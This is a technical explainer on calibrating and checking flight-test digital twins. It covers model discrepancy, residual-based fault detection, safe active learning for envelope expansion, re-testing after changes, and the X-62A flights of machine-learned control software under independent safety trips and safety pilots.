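Here x is the test condition, such as the speed, altitude and weight. The uncertain parameters θ, such as the pitch stiffness C_mα, have the same values at every x. The discrepancy δ(x) is the model's error at x even with the best θ. The noise changes each time a crew repeats the same test point. A discrepancy model is an estimate of δ fitted to the residuals.

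Modellers usually adjusted θ until the output looked right and then used the model as if it were correct. In response, Kennedy and O'Hagan, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, developed a method that kept the leftover error in the calculation, along with the remaining uncertainty about θ. They first tested it on a radiation release at Tomsk, in Russia, and a simulated nuclear accident.

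A falling ball shows why δ is needed. *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) describes a model that predicts the ball's height from its starting speed and the strength of gravity but leaves out air drag. No choice of speed and gravity makes the predicted curve match the real one all the way down. Fitting the model anyway would give too low a value for gravity, because weaker gravity is the model's closest substitute for drag.

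### Why parameters and discrepancy are hard to separate

A clear demonstration of the problem uses an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) analyses this machine, and O'Hagan gave the numbers in a 2015 talk, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*.

The model is work = βx, where x is the effort and β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share, so the real output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the machine delivers 2.17 units of work instead of the ideal 2.60. Suppose that an engineer ignores δ and fits β to noisy measurements. The table gives the estimates and their standard deviations:

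| Measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 91 measurements at the higher efforts, the estimate is 17 of its own standard deviations from the true value. It also depends on where the engineer measured. In flight testing, a coefficient that keeps shifting as the crew moves to new conditions is therefore a warning that the model has the wrong form, although some coefficients change with speed for physical reasons.

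O'Hagan then included δ, using a Gaussian process centred on zero. The uncertainty in β became much wider and no longer shrank misleadingly as data accumulated, but the estimate still missed 0.65. This is because every β has a δ that reproduces the machine perfectly, namely the real output minus βx. At an effort of 4, the discrepancy is −0.43 with β = 0.65 and −0.09 with β = 0.565. Both pairs give 2.17, and no quantity of measurements at any effort can favour one over the other. The choice between them depends on the prior, the assumptions about δ that the engineer made before seeing the data. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that this influence can persist however much data the engineer collects.

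The confusion is harmless for predictions between the efforts that the engineer has measured, where the sum of model and discrepancy is accurate and improves with more data, however it is split. Outside that range the sum isn't reliable, and measurements up to an effort of 4 did not sharpen the prediction at 6. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a warm medium and cools as the medium cools. A model that ignored δ and was fitted only to the early part of the heating predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the true peak was 12.2. Engineers face the same problem whenever they use flight-test data from the middle of the envelope to predict what happens at its edge.

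Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency when they used better prior knowledge about the discrepancy. They required it to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat and then to slope downwards, which is roughly what anyone who understands friction would expect. The low-effort measurements then determine β and the high-effort ones determine δ. An aircraft engineer might similarly know that the errors from ignoring air compression are negligible at low speed and grow towards the speed of sound. To predict outside the range of the data, the engineer must also know how δ behaves there, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

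As a second remedy, *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs or testing under several operating conditions, because a wrong parameter usually affects all of them in a linked way. If C_mα is wrong, the twin will mispredict both the elevator angle that holds level flight and the rate at which the nose oscillates after a disturbance. An error in the elevator angle alone suggests a different cause.

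Statisticians can also force a unique split by forbidding δ to contain any pattern that a small change in θ could have produced, as *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes. This makes the answer stable but not necessarily correct. For the imaginary machine, it would give an efficiency of about 0.565, the best-fitting value over the measured range, instead of the true 0.65. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) warns that extrapolations from such parameters may be unreliable.

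### Learning the discrepancy from data

Engineers can represent δ with the same tools that supply the learned part of a hybrid model, such as a Gaussian process, a neural network or the short formula that sparse identification gives. The formula makes diagnosis easier because a wrong parameter in the original model appears as a multiple of a term the model already has, while missing physics appears as a new term. In *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data*, Kaheman, Kaiser and colleagues (2019) recovered both kinds of error in simulations of an oscillator, once with a wrong parameter in the model and once with a term deleted. This works only if the list of candidate terms includes the right ones.

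They also tried the method on a real double pendulum, one arm hanging from the end of another. The textbook model has no friction, so its total energy stays constant. The researchers recorded the swinging arms for 20 seconds, calculated the energy at each instant and used the algorithm to find a formula for the energy loss. The formula also worked on a recording they had not used for fitting, with somewhat larger errors. The measured energy did not fall quite steadily, and the researchers noticed that the table under the pendulum was swaying and storing a little of the energy. They could not have identified the table as the cause from the energy record alone.

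To separate missing physics from noise, researchers rely on repeatability. A missing force depends on the state of the system, so the same state gives the same error, while noise is different each time. Ebers, Steele and Kutz (2022), in *Discrepancy Modeling Framework*, distinguish two ways to use this:

missing physics: δ_f(y) ≈ dy/dt − f(y)

systematic residual: δ(x) ≈ y − x

In the first, y is the measured state and f is the original model. Engineers learn the error in the rates of change and add it to the equations. In the second, x is the state the model predicted. Engineers learn a correction to that prediction and leave the equations unchanged. Ebers and colleagues recommend the first when the equations are wrong and the second when they are right but the measurements are biased.

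They tested both on simulated systems, using Gaussian processes, neural networks, sparse identification and dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear model to patterns that oscillate, grow or decay. In the first test, the model of an oscillator lacked a small force. All four methods recovered the force and predicted new motion well with noise of up to 1 per cent. Correcting the output instead gave poor predictions, and sparse identification failed at it altogether. In another test, the equations were correct but a sensor read 1 per cent high. All four methods learned the sensor error, even with noise, although the researchers concede that an ordinary Kalman filter might have done as well.

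An engineer with an unexplained residual cannot simply copy this procedure, because choosing between the two corrections requires knowing whether the equations or the sensors are at fault. Ebers and colleagues knew which were at fault because they had built the errors in. They also assumed that every variable was measurable. Noise limits the first correction in particular, because it uses rates of change. A random error of 0.001 in readings taken 0.01 seconds apart becomes an error of about 0.14 in the calculated rate of change. Smoothing reduces this error but can also remove the effect that engineers are looking for. The researchers conclude that where random effects dominate, learning the missing physics is impossible without better sensors.

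### Deciding when a residual is too large

A residual means little until engineers compare it with its expected size. Half a degree of elevator is alarming if the readings normally scatter by a tenth of a degree and trivial if they scatter by one degree. The Kalman filter supplies the expected size, because it calculates the uncertainty of its prediction, P, and adds the sensor noise, R. Engineers can then combine the residuals ν from several sensors into one number:

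J = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν, with S = C P Cᵀ + R

The matrix C converts the aircraft's state into the sensor readings it should produce. With a single sensor, J is the residual divided by its standard deviation, squared. If the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, J follows the chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on the number of independent readings k. Engineers choose a false-alarm rate α and look up the limit that J would exceed by chance with that probability. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes this procedure. For one reading and a rate of 5 per cent, the limit is 3.84, which corresponds to a residual of 1.96 standard deviations.

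A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is far too high for routine monitoring. If a twin predicted all 200,000 of the sensor measurements that Brunton and colleagues count in a flight test, and engineers checked each one once at that rate, a healthy aircraft would trigger about 10,000 alarms. At a rate of one in a million, the limit rises to 4.9 standard deviations, and roughly one in five full sets of 200,000 checks would produce a false alarm. But the chance of detecting a real error of three standard deviations from a single reading then falls from 85 per cent to 3 per cent.

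Engineers recover some of that sensitivity by averaging. An error of half a standard deviation is too small to detect in one reading, but the average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the scatter, so the same error is five times the scatter of the average. Averaging delays detection, briefly for a sensor read 50 times a second but much longer for a quantity measured once per flight. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) describes a test on each set of readings, which suits sudden failures, and a moving average, which suits persistent ones. Engineers can run both at once.

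Successive flight residuals are usually correlated, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent readings. Textbook alarm limits assume independence and will therefore produce more false alarms than planned.

Some errors stay hidden however long the crew records data. Steady cruise reveals little about the coefficients, and it will hardly show that the elevator has lost a tenth of its power. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) expresses this mathematically by treating a fault as a term added to the residual, with a size that depends on earlier inputs. Small residuals are therefore evidence of a match only for the kinds of error that the manoeuvre could have exposed.

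### A worked example with the elevator

Suppose that a twin predicts the elevator angle needed to hold level flight at four speeds, and that earlier repeat measurements of this angle had a standard deviation of 0.15 degrees.

| Speed (knots) | Residual (degrees) | Residual ÷ 0.15 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 220 | 0.2 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 240 | 0.4 | 2.67 | 7.1 |
| 260 | 0.8 | 5.33 | 28.4 |

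The squares add up to a chi-square of 37.8, above the 5 per cent limit of 9.5 for four readings. A twin that matched the aircraft would produce a total that large about once in eight million attempts. An engineer keeping a running total would have seen 2.2 after the 220-knot reading, below the limit of 6.0, and 9.3 after the 240-knot reading, above the limit of 7.8. The alarm would therefore have come before the crew went on to 260 knots.

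The result depends heavily on the stated uncertainties. If the engineers had no earlier repeats and estimated the scatter from these four residuals, they would get 0.46 degrees. The chi-square would then be exactly 4 however large the residuals were, so the test could never detect a mismatch. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in more elaborate models, where error can be attributed to either noise or discrepancy with little effect on the fit.

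The result also depends on the twin's own uncertainty. If each prediction has an independent standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, the chi-square falls to 7.6, below the limit. But model errors at neighbouring speeds are rarely independent. If the 0.3 degrees instead describes one unknown offset shared by all four predictions, the chi-square is 14.2, still above the limit, because a shared offset cannot explain a residual that grows.

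After the alarm, engineers can fit simple explanations to the four residuals and check how much error remains. The simplest is a constant correction, which would fit a sensor that always reads high by the same amount. The best constant, 0.375 degrees, leaves a chi-square of 12.8 against a limit of 7.8, so the error depends on speed. The limit is lower because estimating the constant removes one of the four degrees of freedom.

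An error in the aircraft's assumed balance does depend on speed. If the centre of gravity is not where the records put it, the elevator has to make up the difference, and in level flight the correction shrinks with the square of the speed. These residuals grow, so the explanation fits even worse than a constant. Three others fit well:

| Explanation fitted to the residuals | Remaining chi-square | 5% limit | Predicted residual at 300 knots |
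|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 12.8 | 7.8 | – |
| Wrong centre of gravity | 19.5 | 7.8 | – |
| Wrong C_m0 and wrong C_mα | 1.9 | 6.0 | 0.9° |
| Error rising in a straight line with speed | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.2° |
| Error doubling every 20 knots | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.2° |

This is how a test team might confuse θ and δ. Engineers who only recalibrated would change C_m0 and C_mα, find that the chi-square had dropped to 1.9 and conclude that the twin was sound again. But the four measurements cannot rule out an effect that doubles every 20 knots, such as air compression near the tail, which would make the recalibrated twin wrong by more than two degrees at 300 knots. A Gaussian process centred on zero would fit the measurements as well, but at higher speeds its predictions would drift back towards the original twin, which was already wrong by 0.8 degrees at 260 knots. Its uncertainty band would widen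 at those speeds, but would reflect the possible error only if the engineers had made it wide enough.

A change in C_mα large enough to explain the residuals would also change how fast the nose oscillates, so a doublet at 260 knots would test that explanation without the aircraft having to fly any faster.

### Sensor, configuration, damage or missing physics?

A residual can come from the instruments, from an aircraft that differs from its records, from damage or from the equations. Each tends to leave a different pattern:

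| Cause | Typical pattern | How engineers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | One sensor disagrees while related measurements still match the twin | Compare duplicate sensors; recalibrate on the ground |
| Undocumented configuration change | The residual jumps between two flights and then stays put | Weigh and inspect the aircraft; compare it with its records |
| Damage or wear | The residual appears or grows at conditions that used to match | Repeat an earlier test point; inspect the structure |
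| Missing physics | The residual is the same on every visit to a condition and varies smoothly between conditions | Repeat the point; run a more detailed simulation; test a second aircraft |

Sensor faults are the easiest to isolate if the aircraft carries spare sensors. Engineers calculate J separately for each sensor and look for the one whose value exceeds its limit. A stuck sensor gives the same reading while the aircraft moves, and a drifting sensor's readings slowly diverge from those of its neighbours. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a collection of drone flight data for research on such anomalies, stresses that the right recovery depends on which fault has occurred, so detecting a fault is not enough.

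An automatic response to a mismatch can make matters worse if it is designed for the wrong cause. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two common responses: the filter can give the suspect sensor less weight, or it can estimate the sensor's bias and subtract it. Both are sensible when the sensor is at fault. If the model is wrong instead, the first reduces the influence of the measurements that reveal the error, and the second attributes the error to a sensor that is working correctly.

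A configuration change may be as small as a trim tab set differently after maintenance. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) addresses similar changes in a laboratory flow system whose initial component settings are known. The researchers run the model with the same controls as the rig and treat any difference between the two above a threshold as a sign that a component has changed. That inference is safe only if the model was accurate to begin with, which engineers can assume for a well-studied rig but not for a new aircraft in an untried part of its envelope.

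The order of test points can make damage and missing physics look alike. If the crew in the elevator example flew the four speeds in rising order on one flight, an error that grows with speed and a fault that grows with time would give the same four residuals. Another pass at 200 knots afterwards would separate them. A residual near 0.1 degrees points to speed, while one near 0.8 degrees means that the aircraft or a sensor has changed since the first pass.

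### Keeping an unmodified copy

Regular updating makes slow damage harder to detect. Suppose an aircraft's pitch stiffness starts at a magnitude of 0.80 and weakens by 0.01 per flight. Each flight gives a measurement of it with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each update moves the twin 44 per cent of the way to the new measurement. The twin follows the decline closely, so the average residual settles at about 0.023, less than half the standard deviation. After 20 flights the aircraft has lost a quarter of its stiffness without a clear alarm. The residual against a saved copy of the twin from the first flight would be 0.20, or four standard deviations.

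For this reason, some monitoring systems keep a fixed reference. *SPECTRA* (2026), a method for finding damage in structures, compares measured vibration with the output of a "healthy twin". It averages the squared difference over successive time windows and treats a rise that persists from window to window as a sign of damage. Changes in load or operating conditions can also alter the vibration, but an accurate twin should reproduce those effects. An aircraft's reference copy would need to account for changes in weight, fuel and altitude, or ordinary flying would trigger false alarms.

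An updated twin also needs checking before engineers use it. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes running the updated model alongside the current one and letting the updated one influence decisions only after it has passed validation. With the elevator data, this would mean testing the recalibrated twin on a flight that was not used to recalibrate it.

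### A test on simulated engine faults

Machine learning can help with diagnosis by learning the pattern of residuals that each fault produces. Wei, Hu and colleagues tried this on a simulated Cessna 172P, a light piston-engine aircraft, in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (April 2026). Real recordings of most engine faults are scarce, so the researchers programmed 19 faults, such as a cracked cylinder or a leaking gasket, into a flight simulator. Each fault changed a physical quantity like cooling or compression, and the simulator calculated the effect on 23 channels of engine and flight data.

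Each simulated flight was paired with a fault-free one that had the same starting conditions, and subtracting the second from the first gave the residuals. A neural network was then trained to classify 30-second stretches of data as one of the 19 faults or normal running. On 480 test flights, it was right 96.2 per cent of the time with both the residuals and the raw readings. Networks given only raw readings reached 91.5 per cent. Across 24 combinations of inputs and classifiers, the choice of input affected the score about five times as much as the choice of classifier, which supports putting effort into the twin before the diagnostic algorithm.

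Almost all of the errors involved two categories, normal running and an engine that "requires maintenance". Deterioration in the second category develops so slowly that its effect is close to the noise within the observation window. The method was therefore nearly perfect on faults with a clear signature but weak at telling a healthy engine from one starting to deteriorate, the distinction that matters most for monitoring.

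The data were entirely simulated. Each faulty flight and its fault-free partner shared the same random sensor noise, so without a fault the residual was exactly zero, whereas a real twin would leave noise and model error in every residual. Wei and colleagues also tested a more practical version, in which a second neural network predicted the normal readings from the recent past, and it performed less than one percentage point worse. But that network learned from the same simulator that supplied the test flights, and the researchers corrected its bias using data from before the fault, which requires knowing when the fault began. All the flights were in cruise, at 4,500 to 5,500 feet and 90 to 110 knots. Wei and colleagues leave calibration against real flight recordings, and tests in take-off, climb and descent, to future work.

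## Which flights should be flown next, and which must be repeated?

After finding a mismatch like the growing elevator error, engineers have to decide what the crew flies next, and the most informative flight is often not the safest. The crew could fly faster, take more measurements at the same speed, or return to a slower speed to check whether the aircraft has changed.

### From one test point to the next

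With a twin, a flight-test team can work through the same steps for every test point:

1. Engineers run the twin at the planned speed, altitude and weight. For each quantity they will watch, they note the predicted value and its uncertainty.
2. They set a deviation threshold around each prediction and, further out, a limit at which the crew must stop. A reading past the threshold suggests that the model is wrong, while one past the limit means that the aircraft may be in danger.
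3. The crew flies the test point while engineers on the ground watch the measurements arrive.
4. The engineers compare the residuals with their expected size.
5. If the residuals are too large, they look for the cause, and they correct the twin only if the twin is at fault.
6. They use the corrected twin to predict the next test point. If the prediction and its uncertainty stay inside the limits, they clear the crew to fly it. If not, they take a smaller step, repeat the point or go back.

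Conventional programmes follow a similar cycle but mostly use each flight to check the model at one condition. Harp, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points*, propose updating the model after every manoeuvre, in the few minutes a pilot needs to set up the next one. They warn that the model will still be very uncertain after one manoeuvre and may change considerably after the next.

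The engineers who first flew the Nova 300, a drone that takes off vertically, ran the cycle with a digital twin and described it in a talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee. They had never flown a smaller version, and the drone followed a pre-programmed flight plan that the pilot on the ground could barely influence. Before each flight, they simulated the whole mission and set its limits slightly wider than the range of simulated values. During the flight, they displayed the simulated values next to the real ones, along with the values expected five seconds later.

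The team set alerts well inside the limits because the drone still had to fly back and land after an alert, which took time and kept loading the structure. A test pilot, by contrast, can relieve the load on an aircraft at once by calling off a manoeuvre. If the team had waited for the drone to reach a limit, it might have been too late to land without exceeding what the structure was designed for.

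The team also ran live simulations of some systems, such as the batteries, using live measurements from the drone. When the drone's behaviour differed from the pre-flight simulation but matched the live one, the likely cause was a wrong assumption about the starting conditions or the weather. When it matched neither, a fault was possible. In one case, the batteries were much warmer than planned because the drone had been standing in the sun, and the live simulation allowed for this. In another, the drone rolled unexpectedly in the hover. The team had no live simulation of its attitude and no wind reading in the control room, so they had to stop and investigate, and it turned out that the drone had been correctly leaning into a side gust.

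The method also created work and new sources of error. During a busy period the team flew with an outdated pre-flight simulation loaded, and noticed only when the live simulation differed from it in the air. Both simulations came from the company's design models for the drone, so an error in those models could affect the limits, the alerts and the diagnosis together. The engineers started with models they had checked in ground tests and widened the validation domain flight by flight.

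The comparison in step 4 sometimes has to be very fast. In flutter testing, engineers look for vibrations that draw energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing within seconds. They measure how quickly each vibration dies away, and stop if the damping falls towards zero as speed rises. *A Data-driven Approach for Rapid Detection of Aeroelastic Modes* (2024) describes a method that extracts the main vibrations from a recorded test point in about 45 seconds on a laptop. Because the data was proprietary, the researchers did not know the speeds or altitudes and could only infer that the test point with the least damping was closest to instability.

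### Choosing points by what they would teach

In conventional flight testing, the team writes the test card, an ordered list of manoeuvres, before take-off, so it cannot use results from the first few manoeuvres to plan the rest. With active learning, an algorithm can replace part of the card by choosing the next manoeuvre during the flight.

With a Gaussian process, engineers can calculate, before anyone flies, how much a measurement would reduce the model's uncertainty. If they measure at condition x, the variance of the prediction at another condition x′ changes as follows:

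new variance at x′ = old variance at x′ − k(x′, x)² / (k(x, x) + σ_n²)

Here k(x′, x) is the covariance between the two conditions, which expresses how much a measurement at one reveals about the other. The variance at x before the measurement is k(x, x), and the variance of the noise is σ_n². Suppose a coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.10 at both conditions and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. Measuring at x reduces the standard deviation at x′ from 0.10 to 0.047 if the correlation between the conditions is 0.9, but only to 0.096 if it is 0.3.

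The formula does not include the measured value, so a measurement that contradicts the model narrows the uncertainty band just as much as one that confirms it, unless engineers also refit the assumptions behind k. Active learning therefore cannot replace the residual test.

Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tried the approach with a pilot flying an F-16 in a commercial flight simulator to learn the pitching-moment coefficient C_m. The pilot flew three fixed manoeuvres, then seven chosen by the algorithm from 136 candidates, each a smooth pull-up and push-over at a set speed. The algorithm calculated how much each candidate would reduce the uncertainty across a grid of 390 flight conditions, with small penalties for burning fuel and changing speed. It searched two manoeuvres ahead, because a very informative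 manoeuvre at the other end of the speed range may burn too much fuel to be worthwhile.

They compared this search with an algorithm that chose the best single next manoeuvre and with a fixed test card. The same pilot flew eight sorties with each method:

| Method | Uncertainty removed | Fuel used (lb) | Uncertainty removed per 10,000 lb of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search two manoeuvres ahead | 0.342 | 753 | 4.54 |
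| Best single next manoeuvre | 0.317 | 929 | 3.41 |
| Fixed test card | 0.358 | 1,667 | 2.15 |

The search used 55 per cent less fuel than the fixed card and removed 4 per cent less uncertainty. Bostock and colleagues argue that fuel is the fairer basis for comparison, since real crews keep flying test points until fuel or time runs out, but they didn't run the experiment that way. They measured uncertainty using the Gaussian process's own estimate and did not report how close each method's final model came to the simulator's actual C_m, so the table compares the methods on estimated uncertainty, not accuracy.

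All 136 manoeuvres stayed within speed and load ranges the researchers had chosen in advance, up to the speed of sound and 4 g, for an aircraft whose limits were well known. The algorithm never had to determine whether a manoeuvre was safe, which is the main difficulty in envelope expansion.

### When the most informative point is the most dangerous

An algorithm that chooses test points only for the information they provide will tend to pick the edge of the envelope immediately, because a Gaussian process is least certain about conditions that nobody has flown. The elevator example shows this conflict between information and safety, since its four residuals fitted both a straight line and a curve that doubles every 20 knots.

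Suppose that the engineers will not accept an elevator error above 1.2 degrees, because they want to keep the remaining elevator travel for recovering from an upset. The two explanations then give these predictions:

| Speed (knots) | Straight line | Doubling curve | Gap ÷ noise of 0.15° | Readings needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 0.78° | 0.95° | 1.2 | 12 |
| 270 | 0.84° | 1.13° | 2.0 | 4 |
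| 280 | 0.95° | 1.60° | 4.3 | 1 |

The last column gives the number of readings that reduces the chance of choosing the wrong curve to about 2 per cent. A single reading at 280 knots would be enough, but that speed would take the aircraft well past the limit if the doubling curve is right. At 270 knots, both predictions are inside the limit. A single reading there would have about a 16 per cent chance of leading to the wrong choice, so the crew should take four. Flying at 265 knots would give more margin but would need three times as many readings.

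The margin at 270 knots is small, because the doubling curve reaches 1.2 degrees at about 272 knots. If that curve is right, noise alone would push about a third of the readings at 270 knots over the limit. The crew would then stop early, losing some flying time without putting the aircraft at risk.

The table leaves out the uncertainty in both curves, which the engineers fitted to four noisy residuals. The straight line's prediction at 270 knots is uncertain by about 0.15 degrees, so four readings near 1.1 degrees would be evidence against the line but wouldn't rule it out. Repeating the slower speeds on the same flight would reduce that uncertainty.

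If the four readings at 270 knots average 0.84 degrees, the engineers have good reason to go on to 280. Under the straight-line model, those readings lower the chance that the true error at 280 knots is above 1.2 degrees from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the readings average 1.13 degrees, the next flight should be no faster until the engineers have found the cause.

Harp and colleagues describe a general form of this reasoning, the "knowledge envelope", which Jurado and McGehee proposed in 2022 to an audience of test pilots. Engineers vary the model's uncertain parameters across their plausible ranges to produce a set of possible aircraft. They label each one safe or unsafe, and the boundary between the two groups is the knowledge envelope. Each flight rules out some of the possible aircraft, and the team uses the boundary to decide whether to continue.

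### Restricting the choice to safe points

Safe active learning builds such a restriction into the algorithm. As *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) explains, the chosen points must be informative and also safe to obtain. In its simplest form, the rule is:

choose the x with the largest σ(x), subject to μ(x) + 2σ(x) ≤ limit

Here μ(x) is the predicted value of the quantity that must stay below the limit, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of that prediction. Engineers who want more caution can replace the 2 with a larger number.

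The rule, applied to the straight-line fit, allows speeds up to 273 knots. The uncertainty grows with speed, so the algorithm would choose 273 knots as the next test speed. If the crew instead took four readings at 270 knots that averaged 0.84 degrees, the uncertainty would shrink and the rule would allow speeds up to 285 knots. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) uses the same principle to find the conditions from which a controller can safely recover. Its algorithm repeatedly measures the most uncertain state inside the set already classified as safe, which enlarges the set. The researchers prove that one variant finds the largest safe set, to a chosen accuracy and with a chosen probability, after a finite number of experiments.

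The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. The rule cleared 273 knots using the straight line, but with the doubling curve the elevator error at that speed would be 1.26 degrees, which is over the limit. A Gaussian process has the same weakness, because its uncertainty band depends on an assumption about how sharply the quantity can change, and flutter, stalls and shock waves can set in abruptly. Engineers can guard against this by applying the rule to every model that still fits the data and flying only where all of them predict a safe result. In the example, this lowers the highest permitted speed to below 272 knots.

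A manoeuvre also has to be safe throughout, because an aircraft can pass through an unsafe condition on its way to a safe one. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds* uses the example of an engine whose controller changes speed and fuel pressure continuously, and the algorithm has to estimate the probability that the whole path is safe. No exact formula exists for that probability, and approximating it takes computing time that would otherwise go into measurements. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the method to models in which the response depends on recent history, as an aircraft's does.

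Any of these predictions can be wrong, so teams need protection that does not depend on them. *Optimal Input Design for Autonomous Aircraft* (2017) recommends trying test signals in a reliable simulation first and programming the flight computer to detect when the aircraft reaches the limits of its envelope.

### Repeats caused by narrow tolerances

Many manoeuvres are repeated for reasons unrelated to errors in the model. A conventional test point specifies a speed, altitude and load, each within a narrow tolerance, and engineers discard the data if the pilot misses any of them. In one large US Air Force programme, according to Harp and colleagues, crews flew 13,500 manoeuvres to complete 2,199 structural test points, so only 16 per cent gave usable results.

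The programme's envelope expansion took about six years, and Harp and colleagues calculate that it could have taken one year if every manoeuvre had been usable. The calculation assumes that all manoeuvres took the same time and that unusable data caused every repeat. They note that pilots must still expand the envelope in steps, test at enough conditions and collect enough data for the statistics. *Optimal Input Design for Autonomous Aircraft* recommends deliberately repeating experiments to reduce the effects of turbulence and sensor bias.

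Engineers can avoid repeating some flights by fitting a model to whatever the crew actually flew. Harp, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes for Safe Envelope Expansion*, tested this on a T-38C, a supersonic jet trainer. They started with the pitching-moment equation for the larger A-7 attack jet, which they knew was wrong for the T-38. They then used a Gaussian process to correct the equation with flight data from slow "rollercoaster" manoeuvres, in which the pilot gently raised and lowered the nose. From the corrected model they calculated how fast the T-38's nose oscillates after a disturbance.

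At 0.7 times the speed of sound, the new method gave 0.317 cycles per second, 17 per cent below the 0.380 from an earlier test designed to measure it. The linear model that Harp and colleagues fitted for comparison was further off, at 0.250. Compared with historical T-38 measurements, the new method's typical error was 0.012 cycles per second at low speed, 0.042 at moderate speed and 0.107 at high speed. The historical measurements differed from one another by only 0.008 to 0.011, though they point out that there are too few measurements to show the full scatter. The method recovered useful information from manoeuvres that a conventional analysis would have rejected, but it was least accurate at high speed, where envelope expansion usually needs the most care.

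### Which old results survive a change to the aircraft

An earlier flight remains good evidence as long as nothing that affected its result has changed. Engineers therefore have to trace a change through the physics to the quantities that each test point measured. Software shows why this takes some care. Suppose that the flight computer moves the elevator in proportion to the pitch rate, to steady the nose:

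δ = k (qc/2V)

total damping = C_mq + C_mδ k

With invented values of C_mq = −12, C_mδ = −1.2 and k = 10, the total C_mq + k·C_mδ is −24. If a software update reduces k to 5, the total becomes −18, so the aircraft has a quarter less damping in pitch. The airframe has not changed, so earlier estimates of C_mq and C_mδ are still valid. But results from earlier flights that tested handling or gust response no longer describe the aircraft.

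| Change | Earlier results that usually survive | Results to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Airframe coefficients such as C_mα | Handling, gust response, loads in manoeuvres |
| Fuel tanks added under the wings | Sensor calibrations away from the wings | Flutter, stall, pitch stiffness, fuel burn |
| New angle-of-attack sensor | Results that did not depend on the old sensor | Calibration of the new sensor, and any software function that uses it |
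| Retrained neural network flying the aircraft | Airframe coefficients | Everything the aircraft does under the network's control |

After a change to the aircraft, engineers can use a twin to help choose which test points to repeat. They run the twin with and without the change at every point already flown. Where the two predictions differ by more than their uncertainty, or where the change reduces a thin margin, the crew flies the point again. The crew should also repeat a few points where the twin predicts no difference. If the aircraft behaves differently there than it did before the change, the engineers have missed an effect and the crew must repeat more points.

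This selection works when a change has traceable effects. Retraining a neural network can alter all of its internal weights at once, so engineers cannot point to a region where its behaviour must have stayed the same. A test that the old version passed at 300 knots is weak evidence about the new version at 300 knots. Repeating every test after every retraining would be slow, so a team that wants to retrain often needs some other reason to believe that the next flight is safe. (Changes to the twin itself raise similar problems of approval.)

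### The X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Its flights are the best-documented case of engineers changing machine-learned flight software and re-flying it in quick succession.

The first flights took place in December 2022 under two programmes, Air Combat Evolution, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and one run by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Engineers switched algorithms in minutes, and could update an algorithm with flight data and fly it again within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how crews flew many test points on each flight, from different starting conditions and against simulated opponents. The programme manager reported no major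 problems but some differences from the simulations.

By September 2023 the team had progressed to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, reports 21 test flights in total and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. They still increased the difficulty in steps, starting the software on defensive manoeuvres before moving to head-on attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

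The team could make such rapid changes because it did not rely on the learned software for safety. Two safety pilots were aboard and could disengage it independently. The Air Current reports that an older automatic system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the machine-learned software. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that the team rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

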